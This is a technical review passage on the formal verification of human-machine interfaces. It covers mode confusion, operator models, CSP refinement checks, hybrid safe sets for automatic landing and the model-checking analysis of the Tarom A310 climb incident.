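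Heymann and Degani's analysis starts from a task specification. Combéfis and Pecheur (2009), in *A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction*, instead started from what the operator can do. They divide the machine's visible events into commands, which the operator chooses, and observations, which the machine produces and the operator notices. An operator model *p* allows full control of a machine if, after any sequence of visible events that takes the machine to a state *q*:

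> commands(*p*) = commands(*q*), and observations(*q*) ⊆ observations(*p*)

The commands the operator expects must exactly match those the machine accepts, but the operator may expect observations that never occur. Expecting an alarm that cannot sound in the current state is harmless, but an alarm the manual never mentioned would surprise the operator.

Combéfis tested the property on written instructions for cooking with a microwave oven. The first check failed because the passage did not mention that the user could open the door before doing anything else, although another passage did. After he added the door, the check failed because the instructions omitted the signal at the end of cooking, and then again because they did not say that the user could press Stop after entering a time. An unexplained signal might well puzzle a user, but few users would be harmed by not knowing that they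 could press Stop at that point. Combéfis proposes a looser version of the property that lets a manual leave out some commands.

Combéfis and Pecheur adapted bisimulation, a standard way of comparing a machine's states, to generate operator models. Two states are bisimilar if each can match every step the other can take, and the matching steps lead to states that are also bisimilar. Combéfis and Pecheur keep this requirement for commands but relax it for observations. An observation has to lead to equivalent states only if both of the states being compared can produce it.

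Suppose a printer enters one of two internal states after the user presses Start. It will report "ready" from one and "paper jam" from the other. Bisimulation separates these states because different reports follow. A full-control model can merge them because the user has nothing to decide until the report appears. If the two states instead accepted different commands and no report distinguished them, the user could not know which command would work. No manual could then give the user full control, so the designer would have to change the display or the machine.

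The 2009 paper wrongly treats this relaxed relation as an equivalence. If it were one, merging all equivalent states would easily give a unique smallest model. But the relation is not transitive. In the machine with three start buttons, "left" matches "middle" and "middle" matches "right", but "left" does not match "right". In his later thesis, Combéfis shows that the merging method can therefore miss the smallest model and, if it groups the ambiguous states badly, can wrongly report that full control is impossible.

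### Generating a model by asking questions

Combéfis's thesis gives two other ways of generating a full-control model. One adds to the machine an error state for unavailable commands and a "don't care" state for impossible observations, then uses the grouping method described above to search for the smallest model. The other uses L\*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning an unknown state machine by asking questions about it. A program answers the questions from the machine model, so the learning uses no data about human operators.

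L\* first asks about particular sequences of events. For the transmission, starting in L1, the answers would be as follows:

- **Lever up, then lever down:** the operator model must allow this, because the machine does.
- **Lever down:** the operator model must not allow this, because low gear has no such command.
- **Automatic downshift:** either answer will do, because the machine cannot produce this observation in L1.

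L\* builds a candidate model from the answers, and a model checker compares it with the machine. If they don't match, the checker returns a sequence that shows the mismatch, which L\* uses to choose better questions. Once the candidate passes, the program uses the cases where either answer is acceptable to make the model as small as it can.

*Learning system abstractions for human operators* (Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2011) compared this approach with merging states and found that neither was clearly better. Combéfis's thesis reports running times for all three methods on the same computer, with limits of 15 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory.

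| System | Machine states | Operator model states | Grouping with "don't care" states | Merging | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle transmission | 8 | 5 | 0.03 s | 0.03 s | 0.08 s |
| Countdown timer, 2 values | 11 | 8 | 0.03 s | 0.03 s | 0.16 s |
| Countdown timer, 12 values | 55 | 30 | 0.11 s | 0.05 s | 3.6 s |
| Therac-25 radiotherapy machine | 136 | 24 | 0.06 s | 0.38 s | 1.9 s |
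| Video recorder | 3,352 | 2 | 22.6 s | 0.48 s | 0.99 s |
| Air conditioner, 2 settings | 13,608 | 222 | No result | 2.7 s | No result |
| Air conditioner, 5 settings | 194,400 | 1,080 | No result | 49.2 s | No result |

Merging scaled best, but in these runs it did not explore every possible grouping. Neither of the other methods finished on the two air conditioners, so nothing independently confirms that 222 and 1,080 states are the minimum. Learning did best relative to grouping on the video recorder, where a large machine has a tiny operator model.

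That two-state model passes the full-control test, but two states are too few to distinguish the recorder's six functions: stop, play, fast-forward, rewind, pause and record. In one situation the recorder starts to play and then switches to rewind without notifying the user. Combéfis describes this as a likely surprise and suggests adding a signal. A designer who wants the user to know what the tape is doing therefore has to state that as a separate requirement. Combéfis and Pecheur call a model that meets this requirement mode-preserving, and their method can generate models that also allow full control.

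### NASA's ADEPT and the Boeing 777 autopilot

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center developed ADEPT, a set of tools for the early design of automation interfaces. Designers describe the system's behaviour in logic tables, which list each action's conditions and effects. In *A Formal Framework for Design and Analysis of Human-Machine Interaction* (2011), Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and colleagues built the full-control analysis into the model checker Java Pathfinder and tried it on a medical device and an ADEPT model. Designers could in principle run the analysis on tables they have already written, although Combéfis calls his tool a prototype.

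The largest test used an ADEPT model of part of the Boeing 777 autopilot, with 38 logic tables. The whole model was too large to analyse because the method lists every state, and each numerical setting multiplies the number of states. Combéfis therefore analysed fragments of the model and restricted the values, for example to speeds between 248 and 252 knots. The program reduced one four-table fragment from 7,680 states and 66,242 transitions to an operator model with 25 states and 180 transitions. In another fragment, he found a potential mode confusion and identified its cause.

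For a much smaller fragment, the knob for selecting airspeed, the machine model had nine states and the operator model had five, one for each speed, because the pilot had to know when the knob had reached the end of its range. Once Combéfis made the selected speed visible on the display, the operator model needed only one state, because the pilot could read the speed instead of keeping track of it. The autopilot work also prompted Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur, in *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, to consider models that combine events with information about the machine's state.

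The way analysts model useless button presses has a similar effect. In the first air conditioner model, Combéfis and Pecheur reduced 154 states to 27, dropping fan speed and air swing but keeping every temperature. They had to keep the temperatures because the "up" button was unavailable at the highest and "down" at the lowest. If they had modelled these presses as allowed but without effect, the user could have ignored the temperature too. The appliance would have been the same, so part of the difference in size comes from the analysts' conventions, not from anything the user has to learn.

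### Whether people would find the smallest model easier

Combéfis and Pecheur write that minimal models are easier for users to cope with and should lead to simpler documentation, shorter training and less risk of confusion, but they do not test this. No published experiment appears to have measured whether people learn faster or make fewer mistakes with a generated manual or display than with one a designer made.

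Their expectation is reasonable when the algorithm removes a distinction that is irrelevant to the task, such as the torque level in high gear. But the number of states is a poor measure of difficulty. When Combéfis made all the variables in the four-table autopilot fragment visible, the operator model shrank from 25 states to one, while the number of transitions rose from 180 to 10,270. No model can have fewer states, but nobody could memorise this one as a list of transitions. For the countdown timer, the number of states overstates the difficulty. Its model grows from 8 states to 30 as the range goes from 2 values to 12, although a person would probably learn a rule about counting down that works for any range.

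The groups may also make little sense to a person. The air conditioner's smaller model merges cooling states with idle states because the same commands work in both. A user who hears the cooling stop may reasonably think the machine has changed mode. When there are two smallest models, as with the three start buttons, the algorithm has no criterion for choosing the grouping that people would find more natural.

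A minimal model can also leave the operator with no way to recover from a lapse. With the five-state transmission model, a driver who misses the upshift from L2 to L3 will expect the lever to select medium gear but get high gear instead. The model is correct, but it depends on the driver noticing every shift in low gear and remembering the count. A light that stays on throughout L3 would let the driver correct the mistake at the next glance. The algorithm would treat that light and a brief signal at each change as equally sufficient, because it models an operator who never misses a change.

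## Defining mode confusion as a mismatch between expected and perceived behaviour

A driver who misses the shift from L2 to L3 can be wrong about the transmission even though the manual and display are sufficient. *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2002) aims to define mode confusion so that it includes such cases. It compares the behaviour the operator expects with the behaviour the operator perceives, and the perceived behaviour may differ from what the machine does.

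The two computer scientists, from the University of Bremen, describe a machine only by events observable from outside, such as a push on a joystick or a sign lighting up. They treat two internal states as different only if the machine might behave differently afterwards. They chose this view because the operator cannot see inside the machine.

### Traces, refusals and refinement

The definition uses CSP, a formal language that describes a system by the events it can take part in. A trace is a sequence of events the system can perform. A refusal is a set of events it may decline after a given trace. A trace paired with such a refusal is called a "failure", which does not imply a malfunction.

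An example from Bredereke and Lankenau with only two events shows why refusals matter. A caller has dialled a number and expects either a ringing tone or a busy tone. Suppose the caller does not know which it will be, and the example ends with the tone.

This caller's expectation has three traces: "ringing", "busy" and the empty trace, before any tone sounds. The caller accepts that the phone will withhold one of the tones, but not both.

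| Phone | Its traces | What it may refuse after dialling | Does it surprise this caller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the ringing tone | Empty, ringing | The busy tone | No |
| Gives one tone or the other | Empty, ringing, busy | Either tone, but not both | No |
| Stays silent | Empty | Both tones | Yes |

Nothing has happened yet on the silent phone, so it has no trace that the caller did not expect, and comparing traces alone would miss the fault. Comparing refusals reveals it, because the caller expects one of two tones and the phone may give neither.

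A system *P* refines a description *S* if *P* does only what *S* allows and refuses only what *S* lets it refuse. In symbols:

> traces(*P*) ⊆ traces(*S*) and failures(*P*) ⊆ failures(*S*)

The first two phones refine the caller's expectation, but the silent one does not. The result also depends on the caller. Someone certain of hearing a ringing tone could be surprised by the second phone, because "busy" is not among the traces they expect.

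### Adding the operator's senses

To apply this to an operator, Bredereke and Lankenau use four descriptions.

| Description | Symbol | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Actual behaviour | REQ | What the machine and its surroundings can do |
| Senses | SENSE | How real events become events in the operator's mind, including delays and omissions |
| Believed behaviour | REQᴹ | What the operator thinks the machine and its surroundings can do |
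| Beliefs about the senses | SENSEᴹ | What the operator thinks they will and will not notice |

SENSE(REQ) is then the behaviour the operator perceives, and SENSEᴹ(REQᴹ) is the behaviour the operator expects to perceive. An automation surprise occurs exactly when the perceived behaviour does not refine the expected behaviour:

> SENSE(REQ) does not refine SENSEᴹ(REQᴹ)

The fourth description is included because people can allow for their own limits. A caller on a noisy street who hears no tone may not be surprised, because they know they could have missed it.

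Mode confusion has the same definition, except that the analyst first reduces each description to what matters for safety. For example, an automated wheelchair travelling at 81.5 or 82 centimetres per second is described as "fast". The wheelchair is in a different state when it is about to steer at 30 degrees than when it is about to steer at 35, but both states belong to the same mode if the difference does not affect how it avoids obstacles. The operator makes a similar reduction mentally when concentrating on safety, but may do it differently from the analyst.

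This definition classifies some cases differently from ordinary usage. A pilot who knows the mode but is startled by a sharp level-off has a mode confusion if the sharpness matters for safety, because two modes differ whenever the machine's safety-relevant behaviour may differ. If the sharpness does not matter, the reduction removes it and the pilot has only an automation surprise. The analyst's judgement of what is safety-relevant therefore plays much the same role as the task specification in Degani and Heymann's method, and omissions from it are just as hard to detect.

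The definition also applies to the descriptions as a whole rather than to a particular trip. The refinement fails if any possible sequence of events would lead to a mismatch, even if this operator never encounters that sequence.

An analyst can replace safety with another concern. In an example from the 2002 paper, a cordless phone answers a call when its owner lifts it from the cradle, and the owner then ends the call by pressing the button usually used to answer. Bredereke argues in *On Preventing Telephony Feature Interactions which are Shared-Control Mode Confusions* that many unwanted interactions between telephone features are mode confusions of this kind.

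### Four causes and their remedies

If the refinement fails, one of the descriptions on the operator's side does not match its counterpart. Bredereke and Lankenau use this mismatch to classify mode confusions by cause, whereas Leveson classifies the design features that tend to produce them.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge | The operator has a false belief about what the machine or its surroundings can do | Document the required behaviour completely and precisely, so that manuals and training can cover it |
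| Wrong simplification | The operator leaves out something that matters for safety | Document the safety-relevant behaviour separately, or mark it clearly |
| Wrong observation | The operator misses or misperceives an event and does not allow for this | Check that operators can physically perceive every safety-relevant event, and that they will consciously notice it |
| Wrong mental processing | The operator forgets the current mode, or applies a rule that is not part of their own correct model | Make the machine deterministic as far as possible |

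The last and least obvious recommendation concerns machine choices that the operator cannot see. After a hidden choice between two outcomes, the operator has to keep both in mind until a later event shows which one occurred. Ten such choices could leave up to 1,024 possibilities. The designer can prevent this by adding a signal that reports each choice. This advice is more precise than a ban on indirect mode transitions, because a transition that the operator reliably notices does not add to the possibilities.

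The 2002 paper gives tests for telling the first three causes apart. If the refinement fails but would hold with perfect senses, the cause is wrong observation. If it would fail even with perfect senses, the cause is wrong knowledge. If it holds for the full descriptions but fails for the safety-relevant ones, the operator has simplified wrongly.

These tests have limits. An operator with both false beliefs and poor perception would fail even with perfect senses, so the test would detect only the false beliefs. The test for wrong simplification requires checking the full descriptions, which may be too large for any tool.

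The fourth cause, a lapse by the operator, does not appear in the 2002 paper. A plain refinement check cannot find it, because the operator could have a lapse even if all four descriptions were correct, and the check has no equivalent of Rushby's "whoops" rule.

The surprise in the kill-the-capture event could have had either of two causes. The captain may have held the two-rule picture, which is wrong knowledge, or he may have known the full rule but had no time to see the display change, which is wrong observation. Degani and Heymann's check would miss the second case, but the refinement check can find it if the analyst includes in SENSE the delay between an event and the operator's awareness of it.

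Bredereke and Lankenau argue that their definition accounts for selective perception, which Hourizi and Johnson raised as an objection, because SENSE can drop different events depending on the mode. But they admit that describing the senses precisely enough would be difficult. They advise designers to fix the perception problem first and then verify the rest, which leaves psychologists to deal with the most disputed cause of surprises.

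### The Bremen wheelchair

Bredereke and Lankenau tried the definition on Rolland, a commercial power wheelchair with an added computer, sonar sensors and a laser range finder. The user drives it with a joystick, and the software brakes for obstacles or steers around them. The software infers from the joystick's position which side of an obstacle the user wants to pass on. If the user steers directly at the obstacle, the software infers that they want to approach it.

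The designers had already dealt with one likely surprise. The wheelchair starts avoiding an obstacle without a command, so a user who has not noticed the change will probably keep the joystick where it was. After the detour, the wheelchair would continue in the wrong direction. The software therefore steers it back to the original heading unless the user moves the joystick.

They wrote down the operator's beliefs first so that the code would not influence this description. They then worked out the machine's behaviour from its source code, because no requirements document existed. The operator model has four modes: halted, user-controlled, avoiding an obstacle and steering back. The software is instead structured as a loop that reads the sensors, selects a routine and sets the motors.

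The full descriptions were far too large to check, so the analysis used only the safety-relevant ones. It replaced speeds between −42 and 84 centimetres per second with "standing still", "slow" and "fast", and kept only the nearest obstacle on the path. The two specifications together had about 720 lines, excluding comments. In one check, FDR, a model checker that can test failures refinement, explored about 100,000 states and 300,000 transitions.

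Bredereke and Lankenau found one confusion during modelling, when they had to specify what the user can see. When the wheelchair turns, its back swings outwards and may come close to an obstacle behind the user's head. The wheelchair detects this and changes its motion, but the user cannot see why. FDR later produced a similar example. The user drives quickly into a right-hand curve and sees an obstacle at a safe distance. The wheelchair then stops because of a second, nearer obstacle that the user has not seen.

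FDR also found two confusions that the researchers had not known about. In one, the user pushes the joystick fully forward and then to the right before feeling any acceleration. According to the operator model, the acceleration should come before the second joystick movement. The wheelchair has responded correctly, but people feel the joystick almost at once and may take longer to sense that they are moving. Bredereke and Lankenau do not consider this serious, because the wheelchair travels at only about 6 kilometres per hour and the user soon feels the movement.

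The other confusion concerned the wheelchair's steering at a standstill. The user believed that it returned to straight ahead whenever the speed was zero, but a user can turn the wheels before moving off by pointing the joystick to the right. In a tight space, a user who starts to steer only once the wheelchair is moving will make a wider turn and may not get past an obstacle. Bredereke and Lankenau attribute the false belief to overgeneralising from frequent experience.

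The only operator they modelled was Lankenau, the paper's second author. He had driven the wheelchair extensively, had seen its source code, and could write his beliefs directly in CSP. He said he did not use his knowledge of the code while driving. The standstill result is more interesting because the check found a false belief in someone who knew the machine unusually well. But the result does not show how common the belief is, and an expert's model cannot reveal a beginner's confusions.

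FDR found no other problems after these were resolved, but most of the resolutions changed the model of the operator. For the standstill, they "resolved" the confusion by correcting Lankenau's belief. For the unseen obstacles, they replaced his belief that he saw everything with an accurate description of his vision, although they also suggested a light that would come on during obstacle avoidance. For the delayed sense of motion, they assumed that the wheelchair reacts slowly enough for the delays not to matter.

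Correcting a belief is a reasonable way to let the tool search for further problems, but it helps other users only if someone teaches them the same fact and they remember it. Bredereke and Lankenau say that their proof applies only to this user while his mental model stays the same. They add that an up-to-date requirements document could have prevented the standstill confusion, and that a display showing which part of the wheelchair was about to hit something could have prevented the confusion about unseen obstacles.

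### Whether the operator must know everything the machine can do

Bredereke and Lankenau require only that the behaviour the operator perceives refine the behaviour the operator expects. In her CSP version of the kill-the-capture event, Buth required refinement in both directions, which makes the two descriptions equivalent. Leveson's group attributes mode confusion to "divergent" models, which Bredereke and Lankenau interpret as also requiring equivalence.

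The phone that always gives a ringing tone shows how refinement differs from equivalence. The phone refines the expectation of a caller who is prepared for either tone, but the expectation does not refine the phone, because it allows for a busy tone that the phone never gives. A test for equivalence would therefore report a mode confusion, although nothing could surprise this caller. Bredereke and Lankenau suspect that others insist on equivalence because of their tools, since FDR was the only model checker that could test for failures refinement.

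They also count Degani and Heymann among those who require equivalence, but the transmission example suggests otherwise. The five-state operator model allows any number of automatic upshifts in a row in high gear, whereas the real transmission can make only two. The models are not equivalent, yet the driver always knows which gear the transmission is in.

Equivalence is therefore too strict a condition for avoiding surprise. But refinement in one direction has a weakness of its own. Consider an operator who expects that anything may happen, and that anything they try may have no effect. CSP has a standard process for this, called CHAOS, whose traces and failures include every possible one. Whatever the machine does, its traces and failures are among them:

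> every machine refines CHAOS

This operator is never surprised and, by the definition, never suffers a mode confusion, but cannot use the machine for anything. A captain who believed that turning the wheel might or might not cancel the level-off would have passed the check without knowing whether the aircraft would stop at 5,000 feet.

Bredereke and Lankenau accept that such ignorance is undesirable but prefer to keep it separate from confusion. They argue that an uncertain operator may have too many possibilities to track and so make a processing error. This applies to an operator with several specific possibilities in mind, but one who expects anything has nothing to track, because CHAOS needs only a single state.

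A less extreme case shows that the problem is practical. In Combéfis and Pecheur's version of the three-state transmission model, the driver believes that pushing the lever up from Low leads to either Medium or High, which covers everything the transmission can do. If the analyst models the automatic shifts as events that may or may not happen, the transmission also refines this driver's expectation, so the check reports no surprise. But the driver cannot tell which gear the lever will select. Combéfis and Pecheur's composite model includes pairs in which the transmission is in medium gear and the driver believes it is in high, or the reverse, and these are error states under Degani and Heymann's definition.

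Combéfis and Pecheur conclude that covering all of the machine's traces is desirable but not enough. They require full control, which means that the commands the operator expects must match those the machine accepts. This rules out an operator who expects every possible behaviour.

However, full control does not imply refinement. Combéfis shows this with a small machine and an operator model that differs from it only in allowing an extra observation, which could represent an alarm that never sounds. The model allows full control, but the refinement fails because the machine refuses an event that the operator model always offers. An analyst can avoid this failure by modelling the alarm as something that may or may not happen. Results from the two methods are therefore comparable only if their models treat uncertain observations in the same way.

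The dispute largely disappears if the analyst sets two separate requirements. Refinement in one direction ensures that nothing the operator perceives contradicts what they expect. Degani and Heymann's task classes can then supply a second requirement:

After any sequence of perceived events, every state the operator model could be in belongs to the same task class as the machine's current state.

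The five-state model of the transmission satisfies this requirement, but the three-state model does not. CHAOS also fails, because its single state cannot belong to three different gears. The combination is still weaker than equivalence, because the operator does not need to know anything that does not affect the task.

The wheelchair shows why a designer would want both. Once Lankenau's model allowed for obstacles he could not see, a sudden stop no longer contradicted his expectations and the refinement held. But he still could not predict when the wheelchair would stop. If the task requires the driver to know whether the software has taken over, correcting the model is not enough, and the wheelchair also needs something like the light that Bredereke and Lankenau suggested.

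## Surprises that depend on speed, altitude and timing

Extending the flaps of an unmodified A320 during a descent can make the aircraft climb if it is flying a few knots above the speed limit for extended flaps. Below that limit, extending them is harmless, even with the same mode, command and selected altitude.

The models described so far leave out most details of speed, altitude and timing. Rushby's MD-88 model contains no altitudes, and Bredereke and Lankenau's wheelchair model has only three speeds. Leaving out these details keeps the search small, but designers then cannot use it to find which speeds are dangerous or whether the operator has time to respond.

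### Modes combined with motion

A hybrid system is a state machine in which each mode also has equations for how quantities such as speed and altitude change. The automation may switch modes when one of these quantities passes a threshold or when a set time has elapsed. Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues (2008), in *Invariance-Preserving Abstractions of Hybrid Systems*, introduce the idea with a car approaching a traffic light that turns yellow. The car has a position *x* and a speed *v*, and its acceleration *u* can range from hard braking to full power:

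> d*x*/d*t* = *v* and d*v*/d*t* = *u*, with *u* between −4 and 2 metres per second squared

The speed limit is 24 metres per second, the intersection is 10 metres long and the yellow light lasts 4 seconds. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and the car keeps its present speed during that time. The driver then either brakes to a stop or accelerates through, and must not be in the intersection once the light is red. These figures give the following distances.

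| Speed when the light turns yellow | Shortest distance in which the car can stop | Greatest distance from which it can clear the intersection | Between the two distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s | 36 m | 44 m | Either choice works |
| 20 m/s | 80 m | 76 m | Neither works |
| 24 m/s | 108 m | 86 m | Neither works |

A driver 100 metres from the traffic light and travelling at 24 metres per second will run the red light whatever they do, although the car has not yet broken any rule. Control engineers call the set of all such states a backward reachable set, because they find it by starting from the forbidden states and working backwards. The remaining states form the safe set, from which some choice of control avoids the violation.

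The car can have infinitely many combinations of speed and position, but for the driver's decision they fall into four regions: braking and accelerating are both safe, only braking is safe, only accelerating is safe, or neither is safe. An advisory display needs to show only which region the car is in.

### An automatic landing and its go-around

The same researchers, Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues, had already applied this to an airliner in *Hybrid Verification of an Interface for an Automatic Landing*. Working with Degani, they studied an autopilot that lands a large jet while the pilot stands ready to abandon the landing (a go-around). They asked whether the display gives the pilot enough information to land or go around safely.

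The model's three continuous variables are speed, altitude and flight path angle (the angle at which the aircraft climbs or descends). The autopilot controls the thrust and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). The pilot controls the flaps and landing gear, and decides whether to go around.

Each mode has its own flight envelope, the range of speeds and angles the aircraft must stay within. The lower speed limits come from the stall speed for each flap setting.

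| Mode | Permitted speed | Permitted flight path angle |
|---|---|---|
| Landing, flaps at 30 | 55.6 to 87.5 m/s | 6° down to level |
| Go-around at full thrust, flaps at 20 | 63.8 to 97.7 m/s | 6° down to level |
| Go-around after the climb begins, gear up | 63.8 to 97.7 m/s | Level to 13.3° up |
| Holding altitude | 63.8 to 97.7 m/s | 0.7° down to 0.7° up |

At touchdown, the aircraft must also descend no faster than 1.829 metres per second, to protect the landing gear, and its nose must point between 0° and 12.9° upwards, so that the tail does not hit the runway.

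An aircraft inside the envelope will not necessarily stay there. At 60 metres per second on a 3° descent, it loses about 3.1 metres of height every second. Higher up, the autopilot has time to flatten the path, but just above the runway it does not, and the aircraft will hit too hard. The autopilot also has limited control because thrust stays at idle during the landing.

To find the safe set, the analysts define a function *J*₀ that is negative outside the envelope and positive inside it. They then calculate, for each state, how far from trouble the autopilot can keep the aircraft over a time *t*:

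> *J*(state, *t*) = the highest value, over all possible control inputs, of the lowest *J*₀ reached during *t*

If *J* is negative, even the best control inputs cannot keep the aircraft inside the envelope. A program computes *J* on a grid of speeds, angles and altitudes, moving backwards in time. It also finds the control inputs that the autopilot must apply at the edge of the safe set to keep the aircraft inside it.

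Because nobody can guarantee what the pilot will do, Oishi and colleagues split the model at each pilot command, so that every part contains only automatic changes, and compute a safe set for each part. A command is safe if the state in which the pilot gives it also lies in the safe set of the mode it leads to. During the landing, the pilot can safely either continue or go around in any state that lies in the safe sets for both.

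They found states from which the aircraft can land safely but cannot safely go around. According to the speeds in the table, an aircraft landing at 58 metres per second is within its limits, but if the pilot goes around and immediately moves the flaps from 30 to 20, it is almost 6 metres per second too slow for the new setting.

A designer cannot remove these states, because the aircraft has to pass through them to land. Even if the autopilot displayed its landing mode correctly throughout and the pilot knew which mode a go-around selects, the pilot might not be able to tell whether a go-around is safe. As with the two kinds of vertical speed mode in Degani and Heymann's work, one label on the display covers two situations that the pilot needs to distinguish.

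The order of the pilot's actions matters too. The earlier model treated the go-around and the flap change as a single event. The 2008 model lets the pilot start the go-around, gain speed with the flaps still at 30, and then move them. A go-around is then safe from a considerably larger region. The standard procedure calls for doing both at once, so the analysis is relevant to what crews should learn as well as to what the display should show.

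### Turning the safe sets into a display

The researchers then convert the regions into the states of an ordinary state machine. In the earlier study, they divided each mode into 3 × 3 = 9 regions, according to whether the aircraft was inside, on the edge of or outside the safe set for landing, and likewise for going around. They used Degani and Heymann's composite model to check a display against this state machine. The check can reveal error states, blocking states and "augmented" states, in which the display indicates a change that the aircraft cannot make.

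The fuller model of 2008 produced a state machine with 111 states. Oishi and colleagues reduced it with methods like Heymann and Degani's and proposed a display that recommends actions in each situation and strikes out actions that would take the aircraft outside its envelope. They report that the method correctly predicted problematic behaviour in tests in a commercial flight simulator, but they do not say what the behaviour was or how many pilots took part.

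### Computing cost and reaction time

Even with three continuous variables, a fine calculation could take a day, though a coarse one took under an hour. With 100 values for each variable, a grid for three variables has a million points and a grid for six has a trillion. Bass, Feigh and colleagues (2011) write in *Formal Modeling and Analysis for Interactive Hybrid Systems* that formal methods for hybrid systems can seldom handle more than five continuous variables.

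To limit the number of variables, the landing model omits engine speed, so thrust jumps from idle to maximum the moment a go-around begins. Real engines take time to speed up, so the computed safe region is too large for go-arounds, when airspeed is already low.

The pilot's reaction time matters as much. In the traffic-light example, a driver at the speed limit of 24 metres per second who reacted instantly could always either stop or clear the intersection, so the unsafe region at that speed comes entirely from the assumed reaction time. The assumed delay of 1.5 seconds creates a 22-metre stretch in which the driver can do neither, and a delay of 2.5 seconds lengthens it to 46 metres.

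The landing model includes no such delay. If a display shows that a go-around is safe and the pilot acts on it 1.5 seconds later, an aircraft still on a 3° descent at 60 metres per second will have descended another 4.7 metres. The analysts' calculation for the start of the go-around covers only the last 20 metres or so above the runway. Adding a short delay before each command takes effect, as in the traffic-light model, would fix this, though someone would still have to choose its length.

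Oishi and colleagues also assume that the pilot influences the aircraft only through discrete commands such as moving a lever. In *Reachability analysis for continuous systems under shared control*, Matni and Oishi extend the method to people who steer alongside the automation. They distinguish among human input that assists the automation, input that opposes it and input that is neutral.

### A descent that became a climb

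On 24 September 1994, an Airbus A310 of the Romanian airline Tarom was approaching Paris Orly when it suddenly climbed steeply and stalled. *Incident to the Airbus A310 registered YR-LCA operated by Tarom on 24/09/1994*, a summary by the French accident investigation agency BEA, records that the weather was good and that the crew regained control and came round to land.

The A310 had an overspeed protection similar to the one Crow and colleagues analysed on the A320. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Loss of control Accident Airbus A310-325 YR-LCA, Saturday 24 September 1994*, the investigators found, among other things, that the crew selected the go-around altitude too early and extended the slats and flaps too hastily, which activated the protection. A forum post in the thread *AF447 wreckage found*, apparently quoting the full report, says the aircraft exceeded the speed limit by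 two knots for two seconds.

The crew switched off the autopilot but left on the autothrottle, which continued to command high thrust. According to Bass and colleagues, the crew then set the trim fully nose-up, apparently by accident, and held the nose down with the elevator. When they relaxed the elevator, the aircraft pitched violently upwards.

Bass, Rushby and colleagues used this incident to correct a fault in Rushby's earlier models, in which "no aircraft is present". Those models compare the pilot's belief with the state of the automation, but pilots are surprised by what the aircraft does. The three main parts of the new model are therefore the pilots, the automation and the aircraft. It reports a surprise if the aircraft climbs strongly while the pilots intend to descend.

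They modeled the aircraft's motion with relations between one step and the next instead of the equations of flight. For example, one relation is that altitude does not fall while the pitch angle is positive. The model checker may choose any values for speed and altitude that satisfy these relations. They argued that people can only roughly simulate an aircraft's motion in their heads, so a rough model should be enough to find what surprises them.

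This is an over-approximation. Like Rushby's MD-88 model, it is meant to allow everything a real aircraft can do and also some things it cannot. If a search finds no counterexample, that result therefore also applies to the real aircraft, within the number of steps searched, but a counterexample may be a false alarm.

The first counterexample was impossible because the airspeed jumped from 200 to 401 in a single step. This exceeded the limit of 400 and activated the protection. The airspeed later fell to zero. The researchers added relations that limited the change in airspeed to 10 per step and tied altitude more closely to pitch. The second search gave the following sequence, with the selected altitude at 3,291 feet throughout.

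| Step | Pilots intend to | Flaps | Airspeed | Speed limit | Altitude | Automation's mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fly level | Retracted | 200 | 400 | 3,000 | Other |
| 2 | Descend | Retracted | 201 | 400 | 2,989 | Vertical speed |
| 3 | Descend | Extended | 200 | 180 | 2,988 | Vertical speed |
| 4 | Descend | Extended | 201 | 180 | 2,989 | Open climb |
| 5 | Descend | Extended | 200 | 180 | 2,990 | Open climb |
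| 6 | Descend | Extended | 190 | 180 | 3,291 | Open climb |

The mode changes match the incident, but the climb is still unrealistic. The aircraft gains 301 feet in the last step with its nose almost level, because the relations set a minimum altitude gain for a given pitch but no maximum. The modelled pilots also extend the flaps without checking the airspeed, whereas the Tarom crew apparently waited until they reached the limit. Bass and colleagues picked the speed limits "somewhat arbitrarily", so the table is evidence about the protection's logic, but not about the speeds at which it would trigger.

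The guarantee that nothing is missed holds only if the relations are true, and the relation about pitch is doubtful. An aircraft can descend with its nose up, and the touchdown limits in the landing study require it to. Bass and colleagues concede that the relation might fail in a downdraught, but it also fails in ordinary approaches and stalls, unless "pitch" means the direction in which the aircraft is travelling. Analysts can avoid such mistakes by deriving the relations from the equations of motion, as Sankaranarayanan and Tiwari (2011) do in *Relational Abstractions for Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, but Bass and colleagues consider this computationally challenging.

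### Replaying the counterexample in simulation

The steps in this model have no fixed duration, so the model cannot show how quickly the climb develops or how long the crew has to stop it. Gelman and colleagues addressed this in 2013 by combining model checking with an agent-based simulation, in which separate programs represent the pilot, the automation and the aircraft. A simulation can use realistic flight equations, but each run covers only one sequence of events. The model checker searches many sequences at once, using a much cruder model of the aircraft.

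In his lecture *Formal Models for Human-Machine Interactions*, Rushby (2016) describes how an analyst tightens the relations in a model until the counterexample either disappears or looks like something an aircraft could do. Some of the added relations correct the model, while others only direct the search towards a more plausible example. The analyst then sets up the same scenario in a simulator. Rushby, Gelman and Feigh reproduced the flap sequence this way in a simulator called Work Models that Compute.

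The replay guards against false alarms, but it cannot find a surprise that the search missed because a relation was wrong or because the search was not set up to look for it. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Human Performance Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2014) reports that both methods found the Tarom surprise and that the simulation found additional surprises in the same logic. An exhaustive search can miss these because it covers only the surprise its alarm defines, here a strong climb during an intended descent.

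The study applied both methods to an incident whose cause was known and had already been fixed by Airbus, so it is better evidence that the methods can work together than that they would have found the problem first. Houser, Bolton and colleagues later developed properties that make a model checker generate different types of scenario for an agent-based simulation, which reduces the dependence on a known incident. The analyst still has to supply a rule for when the simulated pilot notices the climb and how quickly the pilot responds.

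## Where operator models come from and how far to trust them

All of these analyses need a model of the operator. Engineers can write the machine model from their own design, but they have no such design for a pilot. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) describes people as considerably harder to model than machines or their surroundings, because human behaviour depends on psychological, neurological and social factors that are hard to describe formally.

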